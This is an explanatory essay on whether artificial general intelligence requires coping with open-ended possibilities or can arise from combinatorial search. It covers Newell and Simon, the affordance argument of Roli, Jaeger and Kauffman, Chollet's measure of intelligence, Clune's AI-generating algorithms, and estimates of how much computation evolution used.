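# Open-world generality versus combinatorial search as routes to artificial general intelligence

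## What are the two routes, and when are an agent's options given in advance?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to learn and do the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about what it takes to build one. Some hold that general intelligence is the ability to cope with an open world, where nobody can list the possible actions, uses or goals in advance. Others hold that a large enough search can produce it by recombining existing methods. The dispute is older than the term AGI, and much of it is about what a machine needs to know before it can start looking for an answer.

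The rules of chess determine every legal move in any position, so a chess program only has to choose one. A person with water coming through the ceiling has no such list of options. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) describes a repair in which a cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag is stuffed into the hole and held there with duct tape. To come up with this, the person has to notice that a cork can be a plug and that wax keeps water out of cloth. They also have to decide whether stopping the drip for a few days counts as a repair or whether the roof must be mended.

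### Lists, rules and neither

A system's option space is the set of actions, designs or answers it chooses among. There are three cases to distinguish, which people who argue about AGI tend to reduce to a contrast between closed and open problems.

Some agents' options can be listed in advance. The first player at tic-tac-toe has nine squares to choose from, and a program can check every way the game could continue. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that such a program does not generalize at all, because it never faces uncertainty.

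Other option spaces are defined by a rule, and nobody ever lists all the options it generates. Examples include chess positions, the proofs of a formal logic, and the programs of a computer language. Such a space can be infinite and still completely specified, because the rule determines whether any candidate belongs to it. Roli and colleagues compare it to a box of toy bricks, where the shape of the bricks determines how they join, however many there are.

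For the leaking ceiling, neither a list nor a rule gives the options in advance. The same three researchers illustrate this by adding sticky tape and a cutter to the box of bricks. Tape joins bricks in ways their studs do not allow, and a cutter makes pieces of any shape, so nobody can write down all the components and their permitted combinations. Their other example is an engine block, which can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, weigh down paper, hold wine bottles in its cylinder bores or crack coconuts on a corner. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight does not let anyone deduce that it can crack coconuts. An open environment is a setting in which nobody has specified the relevant options, categories or goals beforehand.

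The two views disagree about whether a person or machine could supply the missing rule, not about the size of the option space. The fact that nobody has given a rule does not show that none exists. A robot's motor commands do form a rule-generated space, which includes every ceiling repair the robot could physically carry out. But the space also includes an astronomical number of pointless movements, and nothing in it marks out "plug the hole" as a thing to try. One can call finding the repair a very hard search, or say that the main task is to find the description under which plugging the hole becomes an option. Roli and colleagues go further and argue that no algorithm could find such descriptions in general.

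### Problem solving as search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, gave the search view its classic form. Their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) describes a problem as a test that recognizes a solution, together with a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. The generator works inside a problem space, a set of symbol structures that can represent the starting situation, the goal and the situations in between.

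Newell and Simon's simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A crude generator would try one number after another for X. A better one takes only steps that leave the solution unchanged, and chooses each step to bring the equation closer to the form "X = something". It subtracts CX and then B from both sides, then divides by A − C, with no wrong steps. Most problems can't be solved this directly. If every step offers n choices and a solution is k steps away, the search tree has n to the power k branches, so thirty choices at each of ten steps give about 590 trillion. Newell and Simon therefore saw intelligence as the ability to avoid search. Chess programs of their day searched trees of up to a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom considered more than a hundred. They thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess, but in the 1990s a search program beat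 the world champion.

They also set a condition that applies to any search route to AGI. Solutions must follow a pattern that the system can detect and respond to. If they are scattered at random through the problem space, no generator can do better than chance.

The search at issue in the AGI debate is combinatorial search, which generates combinations of given parts and keeps those that score well. The parts, called building blocks, are existing narrow methods such as a planner, a learning rule or a memory module. Newell and Simon already saw large systems coming together "in a modular way from such basic components". An evaluator scores each candidate. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) sketches a chess program whose evaluator looks ahead from a proposed move and rates the move by what might follow.

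Newell and Simon admitted that they did not know how a system builds a problem space for a new situation, a question they described as "still very much on the frontier" of research. They illustrated the gap with a checkerboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corner squares. The problem is to determine whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take what they called heavenly patience. But the missing corners have the same color and each tile covers one square of each color, so the tiles cannot cover the board. This proof depends on counting colors, which is not part of the space of tile arrangements. Newell and Simon suggested that a solver who finds it may only have moved the search from possible solutions to possible representations, an area they said was largely unexplored.

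Simon's 1973 paper is the best early attempt to explore when an agent's options are given in advance. He listed six conditions for a well-structured problem. They include a definite criterion for testing any solution, a mechanical process for applying that criterion, a problem space that holds every state the solver might consider, and a practicable amount of computation. Proving a theorem in formal logic meets the testing condition because a proof checker can check any proposed proof. It is therefore a verifiable task, meaning that a machine can score the result automatically and reliably. Designing a house fails almost every condition. No test exists at the start, and the materials an architect might consider range from wood and concrete to ice and camel hides. It is an open-ended task, meaning that choosing the subgoals, the methods or the standard of success is part of the work.

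The two labels can apply to the same task. In logic, a proof checker determines what counts as success, but Simon pointed out that a person looking for a hard proof may borrow an analogy from another theorem or work outside the logic altogether. He thought ingenuity generally requires leaving the original problem space.

In Simon's account, an architect designing a house thinks of a floor plan plus structure. Thinking about the structure brings to mind support, roofing, sheathing and utilities. For the heating system, the architect recalls or looks up in a handbook the indoor temperature to maintain and the coldest weather to expect. The architect faces a small, well-structured problem at any one moment, but retrieval keeps changing that problem by bringing in new constraints and alternatives. A robot could revise its picture of a task in the same way, using what it perceives. Simon concluded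 that open-ended problems need no new kind of mechanism.

This explains how a known option enters a problem that did not mention it, but it explains less well how a new category arises. Simon conceded that a problem solver tends to mold incoming information to the formats it already has, and open-world critics focus on this limitation. The evidence for the search account was also lopsided, because many findings about problem solving came from puzzles and games, as Goel (1992) observed in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, and most people sense a difference between those and real-world problems. However, Simon identified the ingredient missing from the programs of 1973 as a very large memory of potentially relevant information. Today's language models have memorized large parts of the internet, so his claim is much easier to test now.

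Bennett (2025) gives a more recent defense in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, arguing that when nobody has stated the rules or the goal, a system can treat its observations as data and search for criteria that explain them, so in theory any problem becomes a search problem. But Bennett also holds that search is practical only where a small number of abstract symbols or well-defined parts can represent the problem, and somebody or something has to find those parts.

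### What would count as AGI

The same evidence can support opposite answers about whether a system is AGI, depending on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considers, the claim passed only under those based on task performance. It failed under those based on skill acquisition, psychometric profiles and graded levels of capability, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that the systems replace labor. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the scoring, so the results are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

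Breadth of tasks is the most familiar standard. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Behind this informal standard they place a formal one, the Legg–Hutter score, which sums an agent's performance over every computable environment:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ)

Here V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to give "more general" a precise meaning. Neither standard depends on how a system acquired its abilities, so a collection of narrow methods would pass if it covered enough tasks.

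Chollet rejects that. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how hard the step to the new tasks is. High skill at chess shows intelligence in a human, who had to learn the game, but a programmer can build that skill into a machine, in which case it shows the programmer's intelligence. He therefore separates situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. His scale of generalization runs from none, through robustness on a known task and flexibility within a broad domain such as driving, up to "extreme generalization", which means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests around this idea and introduced the first of them in the same paper. By his definition,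 intelligence includes coping with an open environment, so a system that needs its developers to lay out the options for each new task falls short however well it scores.

Other researchers focus on adaptation. Pei Wang, whom Bennett cites, defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, proposed dropping generality as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of ordinary computers. They propose aiming instead for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure such a system by how quickly it learns something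 new.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, and the dispute over the word "general" matters less here than the shift from doing tasks to learning them. The proposal covers only tasks with "utility" but does not define utility, even though deciding which tasks are worth doing is a large part of what an agent must do in an open environment.

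*A Matter of Time (2026)* makes a related criticism of fixed tests, that a system can gain skill on a benchmark without constructing the space of tasks. It extends Chollet's measure by dividing the gain in competence by the data, energy, development and time used, then multiplying by a term for how well the system keeps itself going. A living organism scores on that last term, but it is hard to say what a chess program would score.

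### The range of positions

Roli and colleagues hold that no algorithm can reach AGI. They argue that general intelligence requires finding uses and goals that nobody could have listed beforehand, and that only organisms can do this.

The middle position is that machines can reach AGI, but only if they can handle open environments. Chollet holds this view, as do Goldfeder and colleagues, though they use a different name for the goal. An undated post from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, argues that a well-prepared search can invent a fairly sophisticated concept but then stalls. The next concept needs a new setup, so machines still need something to set up the searches. Bennett has a similar view. He expects AGI to be a fusion of search with other tools, and his standard for AGI is an artificial scientist with motives of its own.

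The view at the far end is that search over existing parts is enough to produce general intelligence. Its premise comes from Simon, who argued that open-ended problems call for no new kind of mechanism. The computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed its most ambitious program, AI-generating algorithms, in which search and learning themselves produce the AI system.

Two recent proposals also build on existing parts, but replace search with coordination. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) argues that the bottleneck is the lack of a layer to check and organize what language models have already learned. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general, that pass work to one another. In their example, one agent splits up a financial report, others find the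 company filings, extract the figures and analyze the trends, and the first assembles the result. The group can do something none of its members can, but in this example the task was set before the agents began.

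## Why might no algorithm cope with possibilities that cannot be listed?

Roli and colleagues deny that any combination of narrow abilities could amount to AGI. If the brain were a computer, they say, it might be enough to put together a sufficient number of task-solving methods. They argue that the brain is not a computer, and that everything running on one has a limit that people, crows and even bacteria do not share. Their argument has five steps:

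1. Nobody can list the possible uses of an object beforehand.
2. Nobody can deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm works within a predefined ontology, meaning the categories, properties and relations in which it represents the world.
4. General intelligence requires finding new uses.
5. Therefore no algorithm is generally intelligent.

An "algorithm" here is any process that a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can carry out. The conclusion therefore applies to language models, robot control programs and any future software. If the argument is sound, faster computers will not help. The "uses" are affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for the possibilities for action that an object or situation offers a particular agent. For example, a person can climb a step, but a fish can do little with it.

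### Uses that nobody can list

A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, add that someone could tie it to a stick, spear fish with it and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. They call the number of uses "indefinite" because no specific number, such as 17, would be a sensible answer, and nobody has grounds for saying it is infinite. New uses also appear as the world changes. In 1265, for example, nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection.

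Kauffman and Roli (2023) argue in *A third transition in science?* that uses do not form sets, so no mathematics based on set theory can describe how new uses emerge. They reason that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members, and nobody can prove whether the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because the rule states when two sets are identical and does not require anyone to be able to prove it. The computer programs that never stop running form a set, although no algorithm can list them all. A better reason to doubt that uses form a set is that the word "use" is vague. It is unclear, for example, whether holding down letters and holding down banknotes are one use or two. That makes uses hard to count, but nobody has to count them to find one. Kauffman and Roli describe their case as "not a mathematical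 proof but a conceptual demonstration", and think a formal proof would have to use set theory to show that set theory cannot be used.

The idea comes from Kauffman's work on evolution. Swim bladders probably evolved after water entered the lung of some early fish and the mixture of air and water proved useful for gauging buoyancy. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) argues that no physical law entails the evolution of life, because nobody can state beforehand which variables will matter. Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the possibilities one step from the current state of the world. According to *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), evolution keeps creating new adjacent possibilities without natural selection acting to bring this about. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) concludes that "There is no deductive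 theory of Jury Rigging."

An algorithm has to cope with possibilities that no rule generates, as well as with sets of possibilities too large to search. A simple rule generates every possible protein that is 200 amino acids long, even though there are about 10^260 of them, far more than the universe could ever make. But there is no such rule for the jobs a protein might do in a cell, where the same molecule might catalyze a reaction, conduct electrons or bear a load.

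Even if no algorithm can list every possible use of an object, one could still find new uses. The best counterexample is evolution, which Kauffman and Roli themselves describe as seizing new uses by "blind" variation and selection. The swim bladder evolved without anyone listing it beforehand. Finding one use that works is much easier than listing every use. A machine that struck coconuts against everything in a garage would sooner or later open one on the engine block, and it would only need some way to detect that the coconut was open. Arithmetic offers a stricter example. Kurt Gödel's work implies that no algorithm can list every truth of arithmetic and no falsehoods, yet programs regularly prove new theorems about numbers.

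Roli and colleagues would answer that evolution manages this only because organisms are agents, and they point out that simulated evolution tends to stall. Kauffman and Roli also argue against settling for an approximate model, because without knowing what can happen, nobody can assign probabilities to outcomes or estimate how wrong a prediction might be. That is an obstacle to forecasting evolution, but a searcher can try something without first forecasting everything. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility", and people's inability to state possibilities in advance does not by itself show that a machine could not come across them.

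Step 2 has a similar gap. A program that kept refining its estimate of how well an engine block holds down paper would never find out that the block cracks coconuts. How people divide an object into parts also depends on what they think it is for. Roli and colleagues point out that a car has one set of relevant parts if its purpose is transport and another if its purpose is frying eggs on the hot engine. But people usually work out what an object could do from its properties rather than from another use. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could do the same if it had the right information: that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break against such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. The argument therefore depends heavily on step 3, and on whether a machine can acquire such information for itself.

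### The frame problem

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named an older form of this worry the frame problem. A programmer who uses logic to tell a robot what happens when it moves a box must also tell it what stays the same, such as the color of the box and the position of the walls. Philosophers then widened the problem to how an agent can know which of the countless facts about a situation matter to its task without checking them all.

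Roli and colleagues use the wide version and trace it to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the AI research of the day in a 1965 report. Dreyfus argued that human know-how depends on bodily skill and on a background of common sense that nobody can fully write down, rather than on following explicit rules.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes the truce that followed, when machines were thought able to handle chess and other tasks with clear rules, but not conversation, humor or a trip to the grocery store. Language models ended this truce by holding conversations that people cannot tell from human ones and by passing tests of common sense that researchers had designed to be especially hard for them.

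Dreyfus had a good case against programs whose authors had to write the rules down. But language models are algorithms too, and their success suggests that the obstacle was having to write the rules by hand. Nobody gave these models a list of the facts that matter when someone asks about a leaking ceiling. They learned to judge relevance by training on text, and although they sometimes get it wrong, they succeed too often for anyone to say that computation cannot deal with relevance at all.

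### Does a learned ontology count as predefined?

Roli and colleagues think that no form of inference can produce a new category. Someone who sees many black ravens and concludes that all ravens are black must already have the categories "raven" and "black". Deduction also starts from existing categories, and so does diagnosis, as when a driver whose car won't start suspects the battery. They therefore think a program can only combine the categories it starts with and cannot add new ones.

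The obvious objection is that deep-learning networks form their own categories from data. The three authors reply that the designers still fix the ontology indirectly, because they choose the variables in the data and the function that measures improvement during training. They add that a network with no bias would have to treat every accidental regularity as meaningful. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) goes further and counts every correlation that an algorithm finds in its data as part of its "digital ontology", even those too subtle for any human to spot.

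This reply uses "predefined" in two senses. In the ordinary sense, an ontology is predefined if someone has specified its categories. Image-recognition networks don't have a predefined ontology in this sense, because their designers specify a grid of pixel values and the networks learn to respond to edges, fur and wheels. In a wider sense, an ontology is predefined if the data and the learning rule together determine what the network will come to represent. Step 3 is plausible in this sense, but then nobody has given a reason to think that new uses of an engine block fall outside the ontology. Every program that anyone will ever write in a given programming language is also predefined in this sense. So is much of what a child will come to know, because evolution determined what human eyes and ears can detect and how a brain learns from them. The argument therefore works only if "predefined"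 has the wider sense in step 3 and the ordinary sense in the conclusion.

Roli and colleagues respond in much the same way to people who are impressed when programs do something surprising. They argue that a chess program's move may astonish its opponent and still follow from simple combinatorics, and that programs whose output nobody can predict without running them are still algorithms. These points are correct. But if a program suggested a use for an engine block that had never occurred to anyone, such as cracking open a coconut, the suggestion would be just as useful if it followed from the program's code.

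### The robot and the coconut

Roli and colleagues argue that having a body does not help a robot discover affordances, even though the robot can encounter things its programmers did not think of. They accept that robots learn from the physical world. A four-legged robot, for example, can learn a fast, steady gait from the forces it senses in its legs. But they also describe a robot that has to open coconuts. Throwing them at the wall does not work, and the only other object available is an engine block that the robot has been using as a paperweight. The robot would have to discover that the block can also be used to open coconuts.

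The robot tries random movements, and one of them brings it into contact with the block, which its sensors register as hard and sharp. It has no obvious way to know that this matters and that "can move to the left" does not. It may need to combine several discoveries before any coconut opens, and until then it cannot tell whether it is getting closer. Many learning methods work by making one small improvement after another, but here no improvement is visible until the last step. They say success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

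This is a good objection to random search, but it shows only that the robot would be slow, possibly hopelessly so, not that it could never succeed. Its speed depends on its proposal distribution, the probabilities with which a search generates its candidates. A robot guided by a language model would not have to start with random movements, since plenty of text describes people smashing nuts on hard objects.

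Roli and colleagues argue that a robot has not discovered a new use for an engine block if its ontology already lets it work out that the block will crack a coconut. But very few people would pass that test. A castaway who smashes a coconut on an engine block already knows that hard edges break brittle things. The Caledonian crows that Roli and colleagues admire for solving problems with several tools in sequence also have inherited habits and a good deal of practice. If prior knowledge disqualifies the robot, it should also disqualify the castaway and the crows.

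### Goals and staying alive

Roli and colleagues also argue that affordances exist only for an agent that wants something, and that only living things can want anything.

Their account of wanting starts from how a cell keeps itself going. As Jaeger explains it, a cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids, which take on their working shapes only in a carefully regulated chemical environment. Membranes and transport proteins maintain that environment, and the cell has to make those too. This mutual dependence among processes is called organizational closure, and the cell's resulting ability to manufacture itself is called autopoiesis. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it does not build its own parts.

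A cell must keep working to stay alive, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A bacterium swims toward sugar and away from poison. It has no thoughts about either, but on this view its goal is still to stay alive. An algorithm has nothing comparable at stake, so on the same view "everything and nothing is relevant at the same time" to it. One can store it, erase it and load it again without harming it, and whatever goals it has come from the people who built or trained it.

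Jaeger adds two more differences between organisms and algorithms. One is embodiment. Engineers keep a computer's software as separate from its hardware as they can, whereas a cell's DNA codes for the enzymes that read and copy it. The other is the kind of world they operate in, a distinction Jaeger takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem has a definite starting point, a target and a set of possible steps between them. Jaeger argues that algorithms work only in small worlds, while organisms live in a large one, where information is scarce and often misleading and most problems are ill-defined. Jaeger would rename the field of artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry".

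A program's variables have exact values, but the things they describe can be arbitrarily messy. A self-driving car receives precise numbers from its cameras about a street whose contents nobody has specified. Roli and colleagues also say that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from the history of its own organization. That is hard to reconcile with machine learning, because a trained network's response depends on weights built up during training, and a program with a memory can respond to the same question differently on different days.

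Even if only living things have goals in the authors' sense, it would take a further argument to show that nothing else can find new uses. A roofer who comes to mend a ceiling did not choose that goal, and seeing that a cork would fit the hole has little to do with the roofer's survival. The authors might answer that people can see such things only because they have spent their lives caring about what happens to them. That may be how people develop the ability, but it does not show that there is no other way to get it.

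Researchers who tie intelligence to life disagree about whether life is beyond computation. In *Narrow and general intelligence*, an editorial for a collection of papers on AGI, Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) report that many of the collection's editors trace general intelligence to the need to keep a living body in balance. One of these editors treats the genome as a code that produces the novelty of complex life. If this view is right, living things are examples of what algorithms can do.

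### Relevance realization

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the argument that depends less on lists of uses. The paper uses "relevance realization" to mean the process by which an agent picks out what matters in a situation, turning an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. What matters depends on the agent. To a single-celled paramecium, water is like thick syrup that it has to drill through, while a porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body.

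One objection to Newell and Simon's account of problem solving as search through a problem space is that an agent must decide which features of the situation are relevant before it can set up that space. If it decides by searching, that second search needs its own space, which somebody or something must also choose, and so on without end. Rules of thumb do not help, according to this objection, because an agent has to recognize what kind of problem it faces before it can pick the right rule.

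The regress is real, but something must stop it in organisms. In the paper's account, a bacterium tells food from poison with a mechanism it inherited after its ancestors went through "endless runs of trial-and-error", so it never has to search for the right search space. Training could stop the regress in a machine in the same way, by leaving it with rough dispositions to notice some things and ignore others. To rule this out, the paper has to rely on its claim that a machine's goals come from outside the machine.

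They discuss an earlier theory in which an agent works out what is relevant by playing opposed strategies against each other, such as exploring new options against exploiting familiar ones. They concede that this theory is entirely computational, but object that it takes the agent's goals for granted and doesn't make clear how expected outcomes can affect what an agent does. This creates a difficulty for the argument about AGI, because a computational theory may explain how an agent selects what is relevant to a goal, and mainly leaves out why the agent has that goal.

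Jaeger and colleagues say that no algorithm completely captures relevance realization, though they do not say that machines cannot imitate it. They compare this limit to Gödel's discovery that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Roli and colleagues make the same comparison, but concede that the statements number theory cannot settle hardly ever matter in practice and that a formal model can always be extended to cover a behavior it missed.

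These concessions seriously weaken the argument. Even if every program has some behavior it cannot produce, there need not be a behavior that no program can produce. Similarly, no dictionary contains every word people will ever coin, but any one of those words could be in a dictionary. AGI also does not require a complete model of everything an organism might ever do, since no human has one either.

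### Would the argument rule out brains?

A brain is a physical object. If a computer could simulate one accurately enough, the simulation would produce the same words as the original, including the suggestion to plug the leak with a cork. An algorithm would then have found a new use for the cork. The simulation's programmers would only have had to describe things like cells and electric charges, and their code would not include the idea of a plug. Nobody can simulate a human brain in such detail, and perhaps nobody ever will, but the five steps are supposed to show what is impossible in principle. Anyone who rejects this objection has to claim that some process in the brain is uncomputable and affects what people do.

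Jaeger replies that the objection confuses the world with a model of it. Alan Turing's theory describes a person calculating by rote, so in Jaeger's view it is a mistake to assume that physical processes are themselves computations. That may be a mistake, but the objection requires only that computers can approximate physical processes, which Jaeger calls trivially true. Although a simulated storm will not get anyone wet, a simulated plumber could still give good advice.

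Jaeger and colleagues accept that some physical processes are uncomputable and offer living organization as an example. They also insist that their account breaks no known law of physics and needs no mysterious new forces. These positions are hard to reconcile because, as far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time and memory could simulate the known physics of the atoms in a cell as accurately as one likes. For the first position, they rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computational model captures a living system completely. Yet other researchers have since expressed Rosen's central diagram of a living system in a form that a computer can run, as Roli and colleagues acknowledge. Rosen's argument also does not establish how much the part that computational models miss affects behavior.

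Kauffman and Roli, having concluded that organisms cannot be universal Turing machines, instead consider whether the mind is quantum. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate it, though very slowly, using random numbers for the results of measurements. They would need new physics as well. This is the weakest point in the whole case, because without uncomputable physics in the brain the five steps would also imply that human minds cannot cope with possibilities that cannot be listed, and there is no independent evidence for such physics.

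### Behavior and agency

Roli and colleagues raise another objection to their own argument, one they call quite serious, that it may be impossible to tell a real agent from an algorithm that imitates one. People are easily fooled. At a San Francisco science museum, a dot of red light darted away whenever visitors reached for it. It seemed to want to escape, though it was only responding to their movements through simple feedback. Roli and colleagues reply that organisms are different because they build and repair themselves, and that treating them as real agents explains more than treating them as machines that turn inputs into outputs. This is a reasonable defense of the view that bacteria are agents, but it gives no way to tell an agent from a good imitation by watching its behavior.

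There are two claims here, and they need different evidence. The claim about agency is that algorithms have no goals of their own because they do not make and maintain themselves. Current language models plainly do not manufacture their own hardware. Whether a system must make itself to have goals is a philosophical question that no performance on a task would settle. Barandiaran and Almendros largely agree with the claim about agency. They argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent because it is not the product of its own activity and does not generate its own norms. They also find that it can carry out purposeful tasks, and they warn that dismissing these systems as mere statistics hides what they can do.

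The claim about behavior, that algorithms will fail at certain tasks, is the one that matters for whether search can lead to AGI. Jaeger makes this claim when he writes that algorithms cannot compete with people in situations that call for common sense, involve ill-defined problems or misleading information, or require a change in the frame of reference. Researchers can test this by giving such problems to people and machines and comparing the results. Jaeger also includes setting intrinsic goals, which is harder to test because a machine that announced a new goal might only be imitating someone who had one.

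Even for the testable part of the claim, an experimenter has to decide beforehand which uses count as new and check that the machine has not read about them. A critic also has to agree beforehand that success would count against the claim. Otherwise, whenever a machine finds a new use for a screwdriver, the critic can say that this use was in the ontology all along.

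## Why think that search could produce general intelligence?

Natural selection produced human intelligence over a few billion years, without foresight, by keeping whichever variations survived and reproduced. If that search could produce intelligence, perhaps a deliberate one on a computer could too. Clune (2019) turned this idea into a research program in *AI-GAs*. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start from simple materials and learn for itself how to build a general AI, which Clune roughly defines as one at least as smart as a human.

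### The trouble with building it by hand

Clune thinks most machine-learning researchers are following a two-phase plan without saying so. They first discover the building blocks of intelligence, and someone later puts them together. He lists more than fifty candidate blocks, including memory modules, planning algorithms and ways to stop a network from forgetting old skills, and calls the list "very partial".

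Researchers rarely discuss the later phase of combining the building blocks, which Clune considers extremely difficult. A general AI might need dozens or hundreds of blocks, and a block that works well with some may fail with others. The most ambitious combinations he knew of had about six to thirteen. Fifty optional blocks allow about a quadrillion different selections, not counting the ways to connect them. Clune compares the effort to the Apollo program, and points out that scientists are mostly rewarded for working in small teams that publish a few papers a year.

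Clune would rather have a search find the building blocks and combine them. This is harder than recombining existing methods, because the search has to invent the methods too. His main evidence that it could work is the history of computer vision. Programmers first wrote vision systems by hand, then wrote only the detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. Since about 2012, neural networks have learned the whole task from data, and they do it better. Clune expects learned methods of learning to replace hand-designed ones in the same way.

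His approach has three parts, which he calls pillars. One is a search over architectures, the layouts of neural networks. An outer program proposes a layout, trains a network with that layout, and uses the result to choose the next one. By 2019 such searches had beaten human designs on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had spent years optimizing for.

Another pillar is learning the learning rule. Some methods search for starting weights that let a network quickly learn any task in a given family through ordinary training. Others train a network with internal memory on many tasks until it can learn through its activity alone, without changing its weights. Clune likens this to evolution, which produced brains that learn within a lifetime. One method from his group produced a network that could learn 600 tasks in sequence while limiting how much each new task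 overwrote the old ones.

The third pillar is generating learning environments of the right difficulty, in the right order. Clune considers this the hardest and least understood of the three. Even with all three, researchers might have to supply some ingredients themselves, such as the types of artificial neuron in the networks.

### The argument from evolution

Clune says that learning as much as possible is the only approach we can be certain will work, because it has already worked on Earth. This argument is about whether the approach can work, not whether anyone has the resources to repeat it.

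Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two arguments based on evolution. The first is that if a blind process could produce intelligence, the problem can't be so hard that clever engineers will fail at it. But that requires some independent reason to trust the engineers, and anyone who trusts them enough doesn't need evolution as evidence. The second is about search. If intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce, and computers will soon be able to do as much selecting as evolution did, then evolution on a computer should produce intelligence too. This argument depends on how much computation such a search would take.

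The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or very roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brain as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she credited with 10^4 operations per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. So:

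10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 floating-point operations. By this estimate, evolution took about a billion billion times as much computation. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

Shulman and Bostrom instead based their estimate on the number of neurons in all animals. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes from about one operation per second, in a very abstract model, to about 10^10 in a very detailed one. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year of computing multiplies the required speed by another 10^9. They give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, sustained for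 a year, although their own inputs imply a minimum of about 10^34. A year at 10^34 operations per second comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations, close to Cotra's total. The top of the range is ten billion times higher, only because it assumes that much more of the detail inside a neuron matters.

### What the estimates leave out

Brains do nothing useful without an environment to react to, and Sempere objects that Cotra counted the neurons but left out the computation needed to simulate that environment. Training a Go program, for example, requires keeping track of the board as well as running the player. Sempere did not know how much computation a sufficient environment would need. He suggested it could range from about 5 × 10^11 operations per second, which the video game Minecraft needs, to the amount needed to simulate a planet with a realistic atmosphere.

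The omission matters only if simulating the world takes much more computation than simulating the brains. Suppose the world gets 10^25 operations per second, the same as Cotra's worms, which would double the total. That is enough to provide a computer capable of running Minecraft for every five-meter square of the Earth's surface. This seems like plenty if intelligence needs only obstacles, food and rivals, but it is far too little if the worms need realistic soil. Shulman and Bostrom say that simulating nature down to its microphysics would be utterly infeasible, though they doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would imitate nature so closely.

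In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the environment, but made little progress. They then used sunlight to estimate an upper limit on the computation organisms could have done. If life on average turned energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body or brain does, the solar energy that reached the Earth could have powered at most 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 operations. Both figures are a little below Cotra's, but they exclude the computation needed to simulate the organisms' environment, such as the weather.

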